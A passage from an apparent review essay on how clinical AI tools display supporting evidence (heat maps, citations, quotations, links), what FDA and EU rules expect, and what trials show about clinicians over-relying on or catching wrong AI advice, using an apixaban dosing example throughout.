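If the shading on each screen is scaled to that screen's highest score, passage B is equally dark on both, although it contributed 25 times as much on one as on the other. A clinician would reasonably conclude that the guidelines determined the dose both times. Converting the scores to percentages has the same flaw. On the screen for the model that had already learned the rule, passage A would get 40% and passage B 60%, even though the two passages together had almost no effect.

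A fixed scale, the same for every patient and question, removes the exaggeration. But it leaves both passages almost white when the model would have given the right dose without them, so a clinician may skip the text that states that dose. One sentence beside the passages would guard against both mistakes: "The model gave 2.5 mg a probability of 0.90 with the guidelines and 0.86 without them." The clinician would also need to know that a probability of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the dose is right.

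The display also has to show whether each source supports or opposes the choice being explained. With the choice of 2.5 mg over 5 mg as the target, passages A and B scored 3.74 nats and case C scored −1.45. Software that ignored the minus sign would shade case C at 39% of the darkest colour, which would look like moderate support for 2.5 mg. Using one colour for support and another for opposition solves this. Blue and orange with a written label would be clearer than red and green, since many people can't tell red from green and red suggests danger in a hospital.

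### What citations, quotations and links show instead

A heat map of contributions is one of several ways to present evidence beside a recommendation. Each gives the clinician different information and leaves them different work to do.

| Display | What it shows | What the clinician still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Document citation | A document that the system connects with the answer | Where the relevant passage is, and whether it supports the dose |
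| Verbatim quotation | The exact words of a source | Whether the quoted words cover the whole recommendation, and what the surrounding text adds |
| Link from a sentence to its source | The source sentence that best matches the answer | Whether the match is real support, and whether other sentences matter too |
| Contribution heat map | Text that made the dose more or less likely | Whether that text supports the dose, and whether the model applied it correctly |

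Only the heat map is about what influenced the model. The products that clinicians already use mostly show supporting text instead. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes OpenEvidence, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot as offering document citations, section references or highlighted snippets. OpenEvidence is a clinical question-answering tool that uses RAG, and the other two are general-purpose.

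OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the answers. The answers averaged about 33 citations per prompt, far more than a clinician could open while prescribing.

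An earlier audit directly tested whether sources supported the answers citing them, and found much worse results. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a tool that generates medical questions and uses a language model to judge whether the sources in each answer support its statements. They tested seven models on 800 questions, with about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

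About 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported, even though it could look up pages before citing them. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If its answers were of similar length, more than half the statements in those answers lacked support, so the failures were concentrated in particular answers. A clinician who found one citation sound would therefore have some reason to trust the others in that answer, but little reason to trust the next answer.

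### Whether a quotation supports the whole claim

Verbatim quotations save the clinician from searching a long document, and software can confirm that the quoted words are in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models can support clinical answers this way. They wrote 222 synthetic questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A search step selected the relevant sections, and all 14 models received the same ones. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with an exact quotation after each claim.

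The team then used software to check whether a quotation followed each claim and whether its words appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences. Next, a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, assessed whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. The model received only the question, the claim and its quotations, roughly the same information as a clinician has without opening the source.

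Results for six of the models are below, as percentages of all the claims each model made. The third column shows the claims that would be fully supported if the software added missing evidence from the sections the model had read. The last column shows the claims that were fully supported when the prompt asked for a quotation that supported every point instead of a short quotation.

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by it | With missing evidence added | With the stricter prompt |
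|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |

Claude-opus-5 almost never misquoted a source, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims and partly supported nearly all the others. In 347 of its 401 shortfalls, the claim included a detail that the quotation didn't contain. In one answer, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation covered the aspirin, its dose and its purpose, but not when to start it. In other cases, the claim made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline or extended it to more patients.

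Longer claims need more evidence, and claude-opus-5 wrote more long claims than gpt-5.4 did, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claims under 25 words that had a quotation, the quotation fully supported 59.3% of claude-opus-5's claims and 81.0% of gpt-5.4's.

A similar failure could occur with apixaban. If the system recommended 2.5 mg twice daily because of the patient's age and weight, but quoted only "2.5 mg twice daily", the quotation would be exact but of little use. The clinician needs the part that requires two of three criteria, because without it the same quotation could accompany a wrong recommendation for the patient in case C.

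The large gains in the third column suggest that the problem can often be fixed. For claude-opus-5, a second search found the missing evidence for 316 of the 345 claims it examined. That search needs only the sections the model read and another language model, not attribution scores.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Claude-opus-5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test. The judge agreed with two human annotators, both co-authors, on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 examples. A stricter judge, grok-4.3, found full support for 29.6% of the claims for which claude-opus-5 gave a quotation, compared with 37.8% for the main judge, and its results were lower for the other models too. Answers were relatively easy to support because the team had written each question from a guideline section. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fully supported claim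 can still be wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date.

### Links from an answer to its source

A link can take the clinician to the relevant sentence, which helps when the source is a long patient record. In the interface that Parambath and colleagues tested, clicking a sentence in an AI-written summary of a patient's record opened the original note beside the summary, scrolled to the closest matching sentence and highlighted it. The summary had no visible citation markers, so users could read it normally and check only what seemed important or surprising.

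The software used an embedding model to compare each summary sentence with every sentence in the note and link it to the most similar one. If the similarity was at least 0.70, the software categorised the summary sentence as "verified". The team chose this threshold during its own clinical review of the links and did not validate it statistically.

Forty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors tried the interface on two synthetic patient charts. They gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a high score. Many said they valued seeing the exact line without scrolling through the whole note. All three authors have a financial interest in the result, because two co-founded Abstractive Health, which developed the interface, and the third holds equity in it.

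Clinicians in the study liked the interface, but the study didn't measure how quickly or accurately they checked statements, or whether they caught invented ones. It also didn't compare the links with ordinary citations, so participants who preferred the links were comparing them with other systems from memory.

Text similarity can also link a wrong recommendation to a respectable source. Suppose the model copies case C and writes, "The recommended dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice daily." Passage A contains almost the same words, because 5 mg is the standard dose. A similarity search might well link the sentence to passage A with a score above 0.70 and label the wrong dose "verified". A careful clinician who opened the link would find the exception in the same passage, but one who saw "verified" might never open it. A contribution heat map would instead highlight case C.

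The Parambath interface links each sentence to only one source sentence, and participants described this as intuitive and sufficient. To check a dose, however, a clinician may need the rule from the label, the age from one note and the weight from another, and a single link would leave out most of that evidence.

### Asking about a selected phrase

A recommendation often contains several facts, and a clinician may want to check only one. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the user select any phrase in an answer, then searches for the source text that supports it. A clinician could select "meets two criteria" and read only the evidence for that phrase.

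The system first rewrites the clinician's selection as a statement that makes sense on its own. If the clinician selects "it should be reduced to 2.5 mg", the system has to identify "it" as this patient's apixaban dose. It then finds the supporting text, either by prompting a language model or by comparing the model's internal vectors for the answer and the source.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the system on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. The results below are for answers written without citations. A language model judged how often the selected text supported the fact. Length is the number of words, excluding common ones such as "the".

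| Text given to the reader | Summaries: supported | Summaries: length | Long answers: supported | Long answers: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the source documents | 84.5% | 1,682 | 71.0% | 4,637 |
| Text found by prompting | 49.7% | 32 | 65.4% | 38 |
| Text found from internal vectors | 13.1% | 28 | 18.0% | 25 |

Prompting greatly reduced the amount of text to read, but summaries lost much of their support. The results were even worse when the authors themselves judged 20 examples for each setting. Support fell from 91.5% to 39.0% for summaries and from 90.9% to 59.5% for long answers.

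A common problem was that the selected text left out the wider subject. In a summary about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, the system found the issues under discussion but not the text that mentioned the Supreme Court. A clinical system could similarly return "2.5 mg twice daily" without the heading that limits that dose to patients recovering from a hip replacement. Showing each excerpt under its heading would reduce this risk.

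The poor results for internal vectors show that access to a model's internal numbers doesn't automatically give the reader better evidence. The results don't apply to attribution methods in general, because this technique matches similar text and the test measured support rather than influence.

An interface could also compute attribution scores for the same selection, since ContextCite already lets a user choose any continuous phrase. It could then show "text that supports this phrase" and "text that made this phrase more likely" in separate panels. When the panels show different text, as they would if the model copied case C, the clinician has a specific reason to check the dose.

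### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for that exclusion. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails any criterion can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

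An apixaban tool could plausibly meet the other three criteria because it analyses no scans or signals, uses medical information and makes recommendations to a professional. The FDA generally expects such software to offer options instead of a single instruction, but it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples of excluded software recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with the current label. Case C fits less easily. Under the guidance, medical information of this kind should be independently verified as accurate and reliable, which may be hard to show for one old record and harder for a synthetic patient.

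To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- the intended users and patients;
- the information the software needs, and why it matters;
- how the developers built and tested the software, in plain language;
- relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

Sources should be identifiable, with a date or version for guidelines. The guidance also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the most relevant information first and provide more detail on request.

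Token scores don't help with most of this list, because they don't identify the intended patients, describe the testing or show that the creatinine result is missing. They might help with another recommendation, to show how the software applied its logic to the patient. The FDA's example is matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. In another FDA example, software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the criterion partly because it describes this match and flags missing data.

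For the apixaban patient, such a display could be very simple:

| Criterion for the lower dose | This patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or more | 82 | Yes |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 58 kg | Yes |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.1 mg/dL | No |
| At least two of the three | Two | Yes: 2.5 mg twice daily |

A clinician can check this table in seconds and would notice if 5 mg had been recommended wrongly. Conventional software could produce the table without a language model once someone had entered the rule. For a decision with explicit criteria, a table like this is a better basis for review than a heat map. However, it shows what the rule implies, which may differ from how the language model reached its answer.

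One of the FDA's counterexamples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion for several reasons, including that the clinician can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. Attribution scores are designed to supply that information, which is the strongest regulatory argument for them. But, as in the earlier dosing examples, the scores may not show how the model combined those variables.

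The other counterexample recommends treatments for depression. It fails because the user can't open the full reports of the studies it relies on, and because the software doesn't identify the studies closest to the patient or other considerations such as warnings on drug labels. Scoring the retrieved text more precisely wouldn't fix these problems. The apixaban tool would have a similar gap if its search missed the warning about ketoconazole.

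The guidance also rules out time-critical decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A routine apixaban prescription in a clinic probably wouldn't count, but a decision about anticoagulants during an emergency might. A better display wouldn't solve the problem, because the clinician lacks time rather than information.

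### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which can include AI in medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions describing their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and override it when necessary.

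These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment passed in 2026 postponed them until 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. It therefore applies to Articles 13 and 14, which are in section 2.

Neither article requires token-level attribution. Scores could help a clinician interpret an output, for instance by showing that case C pushed the model towards 5 mg. They could also work against Article 14 if a brightly coloured guideline passage made a wrong dose look well founded. Foppen et al. produced scores, but this doesn't show that clinicians can interpret them.

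A developer who wanted to use scores as evidence of compliance would need to test the screen with clinicians, including on cases where the recommendation is wrong. The developer would also have to explain in the instructions which words of the recommendation the software scored, what it compared them with, whether the colour scale is the same for every patient, and that a pale passage may still contain the right dose.

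## What clinicians do with displayed evidence

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians contribution scores for retrieved text and measured their decisions. Two studies come close. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave physicians retrieved passages with sentences highlighted for their relevance, not their influence on the answer. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians saw contribution scores beside an AI-recommended insulin dose, but the scores were for facts about the patient. Other trials have tested heat maps on medical images, or AI advice with no evidence beside it. A highlighted sentence is easier to understand than a coloured patch on an X-ray, so the imaging results may not carry over to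 text.

### How CORA changed physicians' answers

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a RAG system for dermatology. In the physician study, it searched 72 European guidelines and a textbook in up to three rounds, then passed the ten best passages to Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. The model answered a multiple-choice question and listed the passages it had used, but gave no written reasoning.

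Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The whole session was expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes per question. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and physicians never learned which ones.

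Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (521) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong (215) | 110 | 105 |

CORA's accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, was 87.5% (644 of 736 decisions). Physicians would have scored higher by copying its advice every time, but they would have changed 48 right answers to wrong ones instead of 23. In 17 of those 23 cases, the physician followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA's advice matched the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway, so a few reversals were probably slips or second thoughts.

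The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence, because every physician saw citations with CORA's answer. No group received the answer alone or the guidelines alone. Having a second chance at each question might also have helped physicians, but it probably explains little of the gain, because all 110 corrections came when CORA was right. None came in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong.

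Retrieval may not have helped the model much either. It raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the question set from which the team drew the physicians' questions, whereas it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2% on case reports published after the model's training. The model could probably have answered most of the physicians' questions from the knowledge in its weights, so some of the citations the physicians rated may have been post-rationalised.

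### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy combines the errors that advice corrects with the errors it causes. Chanda and colleagues separated the two kinds of error with two measures from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues. Each measure uses only decisions in which following the advice would change whether the answer was right.

Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct advice after starting with a wrong answer:

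relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong answers where the AI was right

Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / right answers where the AI was wrong

In the dosing example, a clinician who first chose 5 mg and then saw a correct recommendation of 2.5 mg would count towards the first measure. A clinician who first chose 2.5 mg and then saw the system copy case C and recommend 5 mg would count towards the second. Ideally both measures would be 100%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

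CORA's physicians scored 64.3% on relative AI reliance (110 of 171) and 64.6% on relative self-reliance (31 of 48), so they were clearly using some judgement. But the results looked very different once Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by the physician's rating of the citations.

| Physician's rating | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
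| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they saw no support.

Relying more on answers with support was sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did, with support judged by the majority of three physicians per question. But wrong answers often seemed to have support too. The paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 46 of them the physician judged at least one citation supportive. Using apparent support to screen out wrong answers would therefore have missed half of them.

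### Whether the citations caused the reversals

The gap between 92.0% and 34.8% doesn't measure the effect of citations, because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive ones. The physicians judged whether the citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer and just before deciding whether to change their own. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer might have been more likely to judge its citations supportive. Some wrong options may also have been especially tempting, which would make physicians more likely both to see support for them and to choose them.

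The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 17.2% to 52.6% with a supportive citation and from 79.2% to 100% without one. Chanda and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling physicians, which allows for differences between physicians but not for several of them often answering the same question. A few unusually misleading questions could therefore account for much of the effect, and other questions might give a different result.

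In some ways the test was easier than clinical practice. It included only questions for which the search step classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient, which was 45.5% of the full set, and excluded those with more than five citations. Physicians also had to rate every source before they could continue, whereas a clinician who is prescribing can skip the sources.

The highlights also made reading easier and reduced the risk that physicians would rate a passage as unsupportive only because they had overlooked the relevant sentence. Llama-4 Scout marked the relevant sentences in each passage without being given CORA's answer, so the highlighting couldn't favour it. The team hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the publisher's reputation.

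These highlights, like the relevance colours in MED-COPILOT, would be the same whatever answer the system gave. Contribution scores, however, would differ between a system that applied the apixaban rule and one that copied the dose from case C. Seeing those scores might help a clinician notice the copied dose, or might make the dose look better supported than it is. CORA's results can't show which would happen, because no physician saw highlights that depended on the answer.

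### Whether a source can support a wrong answer

An accurate source can support a wrong answer, in the usual sense of giving a reason to believe it. Chanda and colleagues argue that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer, which is correct if support means proof that the answer is right.

The opening words of passage A, for instance, correctly state a dose of 5 mg twice daily, so they support a wrong recommendation of 5 mg until the reader reaches the exception. Multiple-choice questions create a similar problem because they ask for the best option. A guideline may describe a treatment as reasonable, which supports an answer that is wrong only because another treatment is better. A source can also be out of date or disagree with the exam's answer key.

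Physicians answered this question about each passage: "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" Their instructions were to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. A physician who rated a passage as supporting a wrong answer may therefore have been following the instructions.

The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. In one place it attributes the failure to the display of citations rather than to physicians' judgement of them, but elsewhere it says that physicians weren't reliably distinguishing sources on the right topic from sources that established the answer. The appropriate software design depends on which explanation is right. If physicians misread the passages, software could help by showing which parts of a claim each quotation covers. If they read them correctly, closer reading wouldn't help, because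 the evidence against the answer was somewhere else. The software would have to show the best evidence for the options it had rejected, such as the rule for 2.5 mg beside a recommendation of 5 mg.

Independent dermatologists could find out which explanation is right by rereading the citations for CORA's wrong answers, with the full guidelines to hand.

### Citations that people rarely check

A different experiment did assign citations at random, but its participants weren't clinicians. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and invited each to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were cut to three sentences and shown with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links that a web search had found for the answer, while others received unrelated links taken from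 earlier participants' questions.

People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones, though Ding and colleagues report that even random ones raised trust compared with no citations.

Participants rarely checked where the links led. A link's address appeared only when they moved the mouse over its number, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one link. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted.

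These participants only reported their trust and faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so the result is little evidence of how clinicians prescribe. It is more useful as a reason for caution in applying CORA's results to practice, because CORA's physicians had to assess every source. If clinicians in practice check citations as rarely as Ding's participants did, many will respond to the presence of a citation without knowing what it contains.

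Asking clinicians whether they like a display won't show whether it helps them catch errors. Clinicians who tried Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect links rated them highly, but that test didn't measure whether they caught errors. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* compared physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions against objective measures of the citations and found no correlation. It concludes that nobody should rely on physicians as gatekeepers for such tools. That conclusion goes a little too far, because being satisfied with an answer is different from deliberately checking its sources, but the finding does rule out satisfaction as a substitute for testing.

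### Heat maps when the model is wrong

Imaging trials have tested more directly whether an explanation helps clinicians spot a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the largest, published in JAMA in 2023. In that trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed short case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

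Each participant assessed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the AI was a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three it was a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the model. Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

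| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians' accuracy fell 2.3 points less when the biased models came with heat maps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

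This result is a problem for attribution because many clinicians followed the advice even though the heat maps accurately showed the fault. For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted features such as bone density and left the lungs unmarked. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlight on the vertebrae, for example, helps only clinicians who realise that it may indicate reliance on the patient's age.

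Text may be easier to interpret, since "71 kg" in a highlighted case C needs no decoding. The clinician still has to know that weight affects the dose and treat the highlight as something to check. Clinicians in the Michigan trial could have treated a highlight outside the lungs as something to check too, but such highlights made little difference.

Chanda and colleagues also cite a chest X-ray study as evidence that heat maps make radiologists defer more quickly to both right and wrong diagnoses, but the study is narrower. Its 220 participants included 88 physicians who weren't radiologists, and the explanations were boxes that the researchers had drawn around abnormal areas, not heat maps computed from a model. The comparison group instead saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, and nobody received advice without an explanation. The advice was correct in six of the eight cases and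 wrong in the other two.

| Result | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was too small to be meaningful, though the study had few such cases. Physicians who saw boxes came to agree with the advice faster, whether it was correct or wrong, but did not rate it as more useful. A box directs attention to one place, which saves time when that is the right place. Highlighting a sentence in a guideline might well have the same effect, so a trial of attribution scores should record how long clinicians spend on wrong advice as well as how often they accept it.

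Heat maps can also make no detectable difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The prediction accounted for most of the improvement, as CORA's answer may have done.

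The evidence is weak that clinicians trust an AI more when its reasons match their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how far the features that clinicians used to diagnose a skin lesion overlapped with those the AI gave. Among 871 images on which the clinicians and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087.

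### Wrong advice from language models

Trials with language models have mostly tested advice without displayed evidence. They show how much over-reliance exists before anyone adds citations or highlights.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised comparison of erroneous and error-free recommendations. All the physicians were trained in AI and could choose whether to use the model. Sánchez (2026) reports in a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that the erroneous recommendations still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem.

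Under-reliance is also a problem. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians in that trial, like those who used CORA, would have done better on average by deferring more. A display that only made clinicians more sceptical could therefore reduce accuracy.

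*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that listens to a consultation, retrieves text from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, and shows possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose which ones included the system. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

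The study also has a useful method for measuring over-reliance. The assistant ran in the background even when physicians couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. In cases where the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time when its suggestions were hidden and 55.8% of the time when they were visible. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. The 38.8% shows that many wrong answers matching wrong advice come from difficult cases that physicians and the assistant both get wrong independently, so a trial that counted every match as over-reliance would greatly overestimate it.

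### Expertise, training and forced checks

Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to recommend what to do next for 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk. In half of the evaluations, the researchers had replaced this estimate with one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

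Residents early in their training chose the right management 77.3% of the time with correct estimates and 45.3% of the time with wrong ones. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, were almost as accurate with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with correct ones (90.7%). They also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the less experienced group.

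With ten people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The advanced residents had also spent longer in training overall, so the benefit may not come from the rotation. Experience didn't prevent the reversals in CORA. Only three of its 46 physicians were residents, and 20 had practised for at least ten years after residency, so inexperience can hardly explain most of the right answers that physicians gave up. The breast imaging residents saw only a percentage, whereas CORA's physicians saw text from a guideline or textbook. Experienced clinicians may dismiss a bare number more readily than a relevant passage, but nobody has compared the two.

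Less experienced clinicians may also benefit most from AI support, which showed particular promise for them in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Across all participants, accuracy was 62.5% when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Limiting such tools to experts would avoid some errors but would withhold help from the clinicians who most need it.

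Another option is an interface designed to make clinicians think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing an explicit check before a clinician can revise an answer.

CORA already had two such checks, however. Physicians committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they assessed every citation before making a final decision. They still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers in favor of wrong advice. Every group had the checks, so it is unknown whether physicians would have abandoned more correct answers without them, but the checks were clearly not enough.

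The effect of a check may depend on what it asks. Asking clinicians whether a passage supports the answer directs their attention to evidence for that answer. For apixaban, the software could instead ask the clinician to fill in the table of dosing criteria before it shows a dose. A clinician who had just marked two criteria as met would have an obvious reason to question a recommendation of 5 mg. This is harder for decisions without explicit criteria, and clinicians may start to fill in the table without thinking if the check appears with every prescription.

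### Where explanations improved decisions

Some explanations have helped. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that annotated images helped physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays. Both studies used only correct advice, so an explanation that just made people more likely to agree with the AI would have produced the same results. Of CORA's measures, these studies provide evidence about relative AI reliance but don't test relative self-reliance.

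The format of a language model's advice can also affect physicians' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians shown a standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those shown a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study reports a large effect of format overall. A trial of one attribution display therefore wouldn't establish whether attribution helps in general, because another design might work much better or worse.

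The most encouraging result comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, which tested explanations of AI predictions about radiology reports on people without medical training. In some tasks where both the AI and the participants' unaided judgements were wrong, seeing the explanation of the wrong prediction moved participants towards the right answer. They apparently used it to reconsider the report instead of accepting the AI's conclusion. A developer would want a highlight on case C to have this effect. CORA's citations had no such effect in the 44 decisions in which physician and system were both wrong, but the two studies' tasks and participants differed too much to say why.

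### How little has been tested in practice

Most studies of clinical RAG have not tested it in clinical work. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of these systems in health care, with searches up to May 2026. Of these, 140 evaluated the system only offline, and the other 17 tested it within a workflow, prospectively or in actual use.

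Only 22 of the 157 studies checked in fine detail whether the evidence supported the output, and 45 included a formal safety evaluation. People judged the outputs in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the judges agreed. This omission is serious because CORA's physicians showed only low to moderate agreement on whether an individual citation supported an answer. Zhao and colleagues found particularly little detailed checking of evidence in the studies closest to clinical practice, where a display of attribution scores would have to prove useful.

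Research on language models in medicine generally has the same gap. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

When 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used a language model, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the system. Bad advice that reaches the notes doesn't always harm the patient, so a trial of displayed evidence should ideally measure patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions.

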